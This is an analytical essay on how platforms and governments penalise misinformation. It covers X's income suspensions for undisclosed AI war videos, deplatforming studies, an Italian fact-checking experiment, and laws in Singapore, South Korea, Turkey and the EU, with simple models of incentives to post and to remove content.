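On 3 March 2026, during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, X introduced a heavier penalty for creators who post an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that AI made it. They lose all their income from the programme for 90 days, and a further violation ends their payments permanently. 404 Media (2026) reported that X would identify such videos through Community Notes or traces that AI tools leave in a file. The policy does not remove the videos.

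Because a suspension stops all of a creator's income from X, it can cost far more than the video earned. Suppose a creator makes $1,000 a month and an undisclosed AI video would bring in another $300. If X catches the video, the creator loses the $300 and three months of usual income, or $3,000. Posting the video is therefore unprofitable on average if the chance of detection exceeds 300/3,300, or about 9%. For a creator who usually makes $50 a month, the chance would have to exceed about 67%. Suspension therefore deters established creators far more than newcomers hoping for one big success.

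Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) points out that the rule is narrow. It does not apply to accounts outside the payment programme or to AI videos on subjects other than armed conflict. A propagandist who wants influence rather than money has no income to lose. A creator in the programme could remove the identifying data from a file, or post real footage from an older war with a false caption. The caption could still attract a note and cost the creator that post's income, but it would not trigger the 90-day suspension.

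### Original Content Rewards

X had trouble changing a payment system that popular accounts relied on. *X замінює стару програму розподілу доходів на винагороди за оригінальний контент* (Сизов, 2026) reports that in April 2026 X cut payments to clickbait accounts and to aggregators, which repackage other people's posts. After complaints, Elon Musk withdrew another change that would have given more weight to a creator's local audience.

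X then closed the old programme to new members on 7 August and stopped its earnings on 7 September. On 8 September it began inviting existing members to apply for a replacement called Original Content Rewards. Pavithran reports in *New rules revealed* that Allegra Jacchia, X's head of creators, gave copying rather than falsehood as the problem, calling the old incentives "misaligned" because some people were reusing other people's work to earn payouts.

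X's *Original Content Rewards Program* still has conditions about accuracy. Posts are ineligible for payment if they have a helpful Community Note or contain "disinformation or misleading content". The second condition could cover falsehoods that volunteers miss, but the rules do not specify who decides what is misleading or how. The 90-day suspension for undisclosed AI war videos also remains, and later violations still lead to a permanent suspension. Members whose payments X had paused for an earlier policy violation could not enrol when the new programme opened.

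Copied and lightly edited posts no longer earn anything, which should reduce the profit from reposting someone else's viral hoax but not from inventing one. The new programme still pays for attention, measured as unique views by paying subscribers who see at least half of the post in the main feed. An original lie therefore earns as much per view as original reporting until someone identifies it as false.

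The entry requirements may help more than the accuracy conditions. Applicants need at least 500 verified followers and 500,000 views by verified users in the previous 90 days, and must prove their identity before being paid. A suspended creator can open another account in minutes, but rebuilding an audience and getting paid again under the same identity is much harder. These requirements raise R, the cost of replacing an account, for people who post for money and hardly affect anyone else.

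No study appears to have isolated the effect of any of X's income rules on misinformation. Research by Chuai and colleagues on corrected authors provides some indirect evidence, because it covers about a year before the 2023 rule and seven months after it. If the threat of losing income had made authors more cautious, verified accounts (which include X's paid creators) and authors who received notes later in the period might have cut back more than others after a note. The researchers found neither pattern in the number of posts. However, they did not design these comparisons to test the rule, and many verified accounts may not have earned anything, so the study could easily have missed an effect on paid creators.

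### Removing accounts

Removing an account can reduce misinformation even if it deters nobody, because the owner loses the audience. A tiny share of users post most links to fake news, so a platform could in principle reduce misinformation a lot by removing a few thousand accounts.

The largest test followed the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) studied the effects in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, using a panel of more than 500,000 active users. Misinformation sharing fell among the removed users and also among people who had followed them. Part of the drop among followers is probably mechanical, since they could no longer retweet the removed accounts. Many other users who had spread misinformation but had not been removed left Twitter soon afterwards.

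McCabe and colleagues treated the sudden removals as a natural experiment, but they coincided with the aftermath of the attack. People may have posted less about a stolen election because the election was over, or because the violence had shocked them. The researchers therefore conclude that the removals reduced misinformation, but that they cannot tell from their data by how much.

A fall in misinformation sharing on Twitter also overstates the benefit if the same people keep sharing it elsewhere. The study did not measure what they posted on other platforms. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) followed two communities that moved from Reddit, a discussion site, to their own websites after Reddit restricted or banned them. Both became smaller and less active. In one, which supported Donald Trump, the remaining users' language showed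 more signs of hostility and radicalisation. The researchers compared activity before and after each move, so other events may have contributed to these changes. They also studied toxic communities rather than misinformation specifically.

People can also get around a ban by opening a replacement account, but this is less useful to those whose influence depends on a large following. Suppose a removed account had 100,000 followers and its replacement attracts 5,000 in the first month. If each follower is equally likely to see a post, the owner would have to post 20 times as often to get the same number of views. The disadvantage is smaller when platforms recommend posts to strangers, because a new account then needs fewer followers to reach people.

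Lesser penalties can backfire. Chuai and colleagues cite research in which users broke fewer rules after a platform deleted their offending posts or explained why it had removed them. But they also cite research in which users who returned from temporary bans posted more, and their posts were of lower quality. A short suspension leaves the user's audience in place, so its value depends almost entirely on whether it changes their behaviour.

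### Politicians who become vaguer

Platforms are often reluctant to remove politicians, so embarrassment may be the main penalty available. In *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) tested the effect of embarrassment on 55 Italian members of parliament over 16 weeks in 2021, working with the fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica.

In each of ten weeks, the researchers randomly chose one politician from those who had made an incorrect statement the week before, and then one of that person's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published a fact-check on its website the following Monday, tagged the politician on Twitter, and agreed not to check anyone else in the sample during the study. Fact-checkers normally prefer newsworthy claims and try to avoid concentrating on one party, so random selection gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison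 based on their own choices.

Mattozzi and colleagues found that politicians made fewer incorrect statements after a fact-check, a drop of about a quarter of a standard deviation that lasted up to eight weeks. Some of the drop could have happened anyway, since people who have just made a false statement may not make another the next week. To check, they repeated the analysis 1,100 times, each time pretending that the fact-checks had gone to other politicians who had been eligible that week. None of these tests produced a larger effect than the real fact-checks, and the average effect was less than half as large. However, only ten politicians received a fact-check, and right-wing and populist politicians were overrepresented among them.

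The number of correct statements did not change. Politicians spoke less, and a larger share of their statements was impossible to verify. In terms of the sharing rule, a vague claim has a detection rate close to zero, so a politician can easily avoid the penalty by being vague, without becoming more truthful. Across the main experiment, a pilot and an observational study, only 2,257 of 62,918 statements (3.6%) were verifiable, and 448 of those were incorrect.

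The politicians' response to fact-checks is hard to explain as the correction of honest mistakes. Those who had already received a negative fact-check in the previous year reacted at least as strongly as the others, and politicians also became vaguer, which learning the facts would not have caused. Mattozzi and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that each further negative fact-check does more damage to a politician's reputation or career.

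The experiment measures the effect of receiving a fact-check, not the effect of being at risk of one. Every politician in the sample already faced that risk, and the researchers advertised each fact-check around the Italian parliament so that colleagues would know about it. Members of the same party or parliamentary committee showed no detectable change when a colleague was checked. Fact-checkers who want to influence a whole parliament may therefore have to check many of its members individually.

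## Fines and damages set by law

Courts can take a person's money or send them to prison for spreading falsehoods, which goes beyond the damage a fact-check can do to a politician's reputation. Opening a new account does not avoid these penalties, because they apply to the person. Lawmakers can penalize anyone who posts a falsehood, publishers and large accounts, or platforms. Their choice determines who looks for false posts and who suffers from mistakes.

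If a law punishes individuals, officials have to find false posts among millions, and they may punish an innocent speaker by mistake. If it lets victims sue publishers and large accounts, the victims look for the false posts themselves, and a publisher may have to pay damages after a wrong verdict or pay for a long defence. If it fines platforms, the regulator has only a few companies to watch, and each company watches its users. Mistakes then mostly harm users whose true posts are removed, although nobody has sued or charged them.

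The laws in the table are all in force.

| Law | Who risks the penalty | Required knowledge or intent | Who decides | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: false statements | The speaker | Knew or had reason to believe that the claim was false and likely to harm a public interest | Criminal court | S$50,000 and 5 years in prison for an individual |
| Singapore: correction orders | A speaker or platform that disobeys | None for the original claim | A minister, with a limited appeal to the High Court | S$20,000 and 12 months in prison for an individual, S$1 million plus daily fines for a platform |
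| South Korea: multiplied damages | Large publishers and channels | Intent to cause harm or make a profit | Court | Five times the proven loss |
| Turkey: Article 217/A | Anyone | Acted solely to cause anxiety, fear or panic | Criminal court | 3 years in prison, longer in some cases |
| EU: Digital Services Act | Very large platforms | The platform breached its duties intentionally or negligently | European Commission, subject to EU courts | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

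### Singapore's correction orders

Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (POFMA) lets any minister order someone to attach a correction to a post, even if the author had no reason to think it was false (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019). The original post can stay up. Under POFMA, a statement counts as false if it is misleading, even if only in part or in context. That definition could cover the *Chicago Tribune*'s accurate headline about the vaccinated doctor.

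An author who makes an honest mistake therefore has to do little more than post a notice, and the fine applies only to those who refuse. Authors who think the minister is wrong must ask that minister to cancel the order before they can appeal to the High Court, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The court can set the order aside only if the author did not make the statement, the statement is true or is not one of fact, or compliance is technically impossible.

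Knowingly spreading a harmful falsehood is a separate crime. The maximum penalty doubles if the offender uses bots or fake accounts to spread the claim faster. The higher penalty targets some of the people who want their posts to spread and whom labels do not deter.

The government defends correction orders on the grounds that readers can see both the post and the official facts and make up their own minds. But Human Rights Watch (2026) and three other groups argue in a joint statement that ministers have wide discretion over what counts as false and have used it against government critics. The act gives this objection some support because it allows orders to prevent a loss of public confidence in the government, so a minister can rule on criticism of their own work.

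Ministers have used these powers fairly rarely. The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) lists 92 cases since 2019, or about 14 a year. These cases led to 146 correction orders to authors and 39 to platforms whose users had seen a falsehood. Ministers never ordered an author to take down a post or a platform to disable one, but there were five orders to block websites. One of the blocked sites was MalaysiaNow, which had raised concerns about a Malaysian prisoner's execution and right to a fair trial.

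Reports from the public seem to play a small part in detection. Singapore's digital ministry told parliament that its online form had received 1,276 reports since 2021, and that 37 of them (3%) concerned falsehoods on which ministers then issued directions (MDDI, 2025). Nobody knows how many of the reported posts were false, so the 3% is not a detection rate.

Prosecutors brought no criminal charges until March 2026, when they charged Jay Ish'haq Rajoo, a government critic, over TikTok videos. Human Rights Watch says that Rajoo had posted the required corrections. The POFMA Office says that Rajoo missed the deadline for earlier notices and then changed account names, which made the notices inaccessible (Singapore Law Watch, *TikTok user gets Pofma warning for not complying with correction directions*).

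The following month, prosecutors charged the activist Kokila Annamalai with ignoring an order to correct posts about executions and drug trials, according to POFMA Office's *Woman to be charged with an offence* (2026). CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026) describes the resulting trial as the first of its kind. Annamalai had responded to the order with an article headed "I Defy". A modest fine may have little effect on someone who sees obeying as a betrayal of their cause.

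### South Korea's multiplied damages

South Korea's amended network law, in force since 7 July 2026, focuses on large accounts. The Star's *South Korea strengthens law to curb spread of fake news* (2026) puts the threshold at more than 100,000 subscribers or an average of 100,000 views a month. Publishers above this threshold that intentionally spread false information may have to pay victims up to five times their losses. JURIST's *South Korea enforces amended law on false and manipulated information* (2026) reports that the publisher must also have acted for profit or meant to cause harm.

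Multiplying damages makes up for the low chance that a victim will sue and win. Suppose a false video earns a channel 10 million won and costs a restaurant 4 million. Ordinary damages of 4 million would leave the video profitable, but fivefold damages of 20 million would make it unprofitable on average if the restaurant had more than a 50% chance of winning them. This works less well for false claims about vaccines or elections, which may do a little harm to many people and leave nobody with a large loss to prove.

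The law also sets a fine that does not depend on a victim's loss. Once a court has ruled that information is false, anyone who distributes it more than twice risks a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $656,000), according to Security Management's *South Korea Begins Enforcement of False Information Law*. Waiting for a ruling protects people who share claims still in dispute, but it also gives spread seekers time to move on to a new falsehood.

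Lawmakers called the amendment necessary to combat fake news. Journalists and civil liberties groups warned that its vague wording could discourage critical stories about officials, politicians and large businesses (Fortune, 2026). A regulator quoted by Edaily called these fears somewhat exaggerated because reports in the public interest are exempt from the multiplied damages.

That exemption may not help a small newsroom much, since the newsroom still has to defend itself in court. Suppose a true story is worth 5 million won to an outlet, the chance of a lawsuit is 20%, and defending against one costs 30 million won that the outlet cannot recover. The expected cost is 6 million won, which is more than the story is worth, so an outlet that cares only about money drops it even if it is certain to win in court.

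The US House Judiciary Committee (2026) also objected, writing to the South Korean regulator that the law threatened online speech and could punish American companies and their users. South Korea's National Assembly had heard concerns about trade friction with the United States and the burden of punitive damages before it passed the amendment unchanged, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amended ICT Network Act Infringes on Freedom of Expression*.

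### Turkey's prison sentences

Article 217/A of Turkey's penal code, introduced in October 2022, makes it a crime to publicly spread untrue information about security, public order or public health in a way that could disturb the peace. The speaker must have acted solely to cause anxiety, fear or panic. The article does not separately mention whether the speaker knew the information was untrue.

The government says the law is necessary to counter false information and does not target journalists or legitimate reporting, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom. In a joint statement published by the Committee to Protect Journalists, or CPJ (2026), press-freedom groups object that the article does not clearly define untrue information and so leaves courts with unchecked power. One prosecuted journalist said that anything not sourced from the government risked being treated as false.

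MFRR's *Turkey* (2026), another copy of the statement, says that at least 83 journalists have been "charged 114 times". That overstates the number of prosecutions, since Bianet's breakdown of the 114 accusations includes 54 investigations and 39 lawsuits. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with lawmakers' assurances in 2022. Authorities have also used the law against trade unionists, environmental activists and retired people protesting against poverty.

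An accusation can bring a severe penalty even without a conviction. CPJ's *Journalist Mehmet Yetim arrested in Turkey for 'spreading disinformation'* (2026) describes an editor jailed before trial even though he had already corrected the error in his report. The false-positive rate in the sharing rule should therefore include people whom courts jail and later acquit. Jailing people who correct their mistakes also discourages corrections, since correcting a report means admitting it was wrong.

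Arrests have continued. In October 2026 police again arrested İsmail Arı, a reporter known for investigating corruption, on suspicion of spreading disinformation.

### The EU's fines on platforms

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* lists disinformation linked to recommendation systems among them. The Act does not fine people for false posts, and the platforms' duties do not depend on whether a user knew that a post was false. The argument for this approach is that a platform decides what its systems promote and can change them for millions of users at once.

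The Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, fining X €120 million for breaching transparency rules. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users and that X's advertising archive was unreliable (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In May 2026, it fined the shopping site Temu €200 million for not properly assessing the risk of illegal products, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. Neither fine was for leaving false posts up, so they are not evidence that the act deters misinformation.

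The Temu decision suggests that in a misinformation case, the Commission might examine whether a platform had assessed the risk carefully and taken reasonable steps, without needing to rule on each post. However, outsiders may find it hard to tell how much content the Commission expects platforms to remove. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that the Commission has not published the legal records behind its investigations. The X decision became public because the US House Judiciary Committee released it.

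### Why platforms remove doubtful posts

A platform can make two mistakes with a doubtful post: leaving it up when it is false, and removing it when it is true. Let p be the probability that the post is false, L the platform's expected loss from leaving up a false post, and R its loss from removing a true one. If the platform cares only about these losses, it removes the post when pL > (1 − p)R, or

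p > R/(L + R)

Suppose users report 1,000 posts, and the platform can judge only roughly how likely each one is to be false.

| Reported posts | Chance that each is false | False posts | True posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| 300 | 30% | 90 | 210 |
| 600 | 10% | 60 | 540 |

If either mistake costs the platform $1 in lost business, it removes only posts that are more than 50% likely to be false. It therefore takes down the first group, which contains 80 false posts and 20 true ones. If a new law then creates a 1% chance of an $1,800 fine for each false post left up, L, the expected loss from leaving up a false post, rises from $1 to $19. The threshold falls to 5%, so the platform removes all 1,000 posts. The additional removals consist of 150 false posts and 750 true ones.

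Checking the posts properly would prevent this, but the platform has little reason to pay for it. Removing a post from the last group costs an average of 90 cents, so even a perfect human review is not worth $2. If a penalty for wrongful removal raised R to $5, the threshold would be about 21%, and the last 600 posts would stay up.

The strength of this incentive depends on when a platform becomes liable. In Singapore, a platform risks a fine only if it ignores an order, so it has no legal reason to remove other doubtful posts. Once it receives an order, it has little reason to defend a user who may be right. The EU act sets no fine for an individual false post, so the incentive is weaker than in the example, but a platform that is unsure what the Commission will accept may still remove posts to be safe.

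South Korea's regulator has designated nine large platforms that must handle reports of false information. Lee (2026) reports in Edaily that the fines of up to 1 billion won fall on publishers, not these platforms. Critics cited in International IDEA's *Lawmakers approve controversial bill targeting fake news* (2025) nevertheless warned that platforms would remove lawful content, because the law shifts decisions from courts to platforms and regulators.

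KISO, a self-regulatory body for South Korean internet companies, has shown restraint in its early decisions. Member companies can send it posts they find difficult to judge. Lee (2026) reports in *Two Months Since the False and Manipulated Information Act Took Effect* that KISO found no violation in any of the first 27 posts. About 70% of them were everyday posts, such as reviews of restaurants and beauty salons.

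KISO made its first findings of false information on 22 September, when it asked members to remove 3 of 11 posts. 변 (2026) describes the three posts in *KISO 허위조작정보 조치 사례 나왔다…입법조사처는 "규제 재정비 필요"*. One advertised earthen beds by blaming concrete floor heating for tuberculosis, and another passed off another company's work as the advertiser's own. The third used an AI-generated newspaper page to distort the history of the 1980 Gwangju democracy movement. For such a finding, KISO's guidelines require that the author knew the information was false and intended to cause harm or make an unfair gain.

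These decisions are only weak evidence that platforms don't remove too many posts, because they leave out posts that platforms took down without asking KISO. They suggest that many complaints under a law against false information will concern business disputes. The National Assembly's research service doubts that a private body can judge every case and has recommended a separate law.

### Effects on falsehoods and journalism

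The enforcement figures from these four jurisdictions count orders, accusations and fines. They do not measure how much misinformation people shared before and after each law, so they cannot show whether the laws deterred anyone. Singapore's small number of cases could mean that people became more careful, or only that ministers seldom intervened.

Notes on X reduce reposts, which is indirect evidence that Singapore's correction notices may also discourage sharing. But a minister can order a notice without the support that a note on X needs from people who usually disagree with each other. Readers who distrust the government may therefore ignore the notice or share the post in protest.

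Self-censorship is even harder to count, because an unpublished story leaves no court record. The Turkish accusations show that journalists have good reason to be afraid, but not how many stories they have dropped. Article 217/A would also not be the only cause of a fall in critical reporting. CPJ's *Turkey / Europe & Central Asia* reports that the authorities seized the independent broadcaster Sözcü TV in November 2026.

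South Korea's threshold gives researchers a better chance to measure the effects. They could compare channels just above 100,000 subscribers with those just below, before and after July 2026, and count both false claims and critical stories about powerful people. They would have to watch for channels that stay small or split in two to avoid the law.
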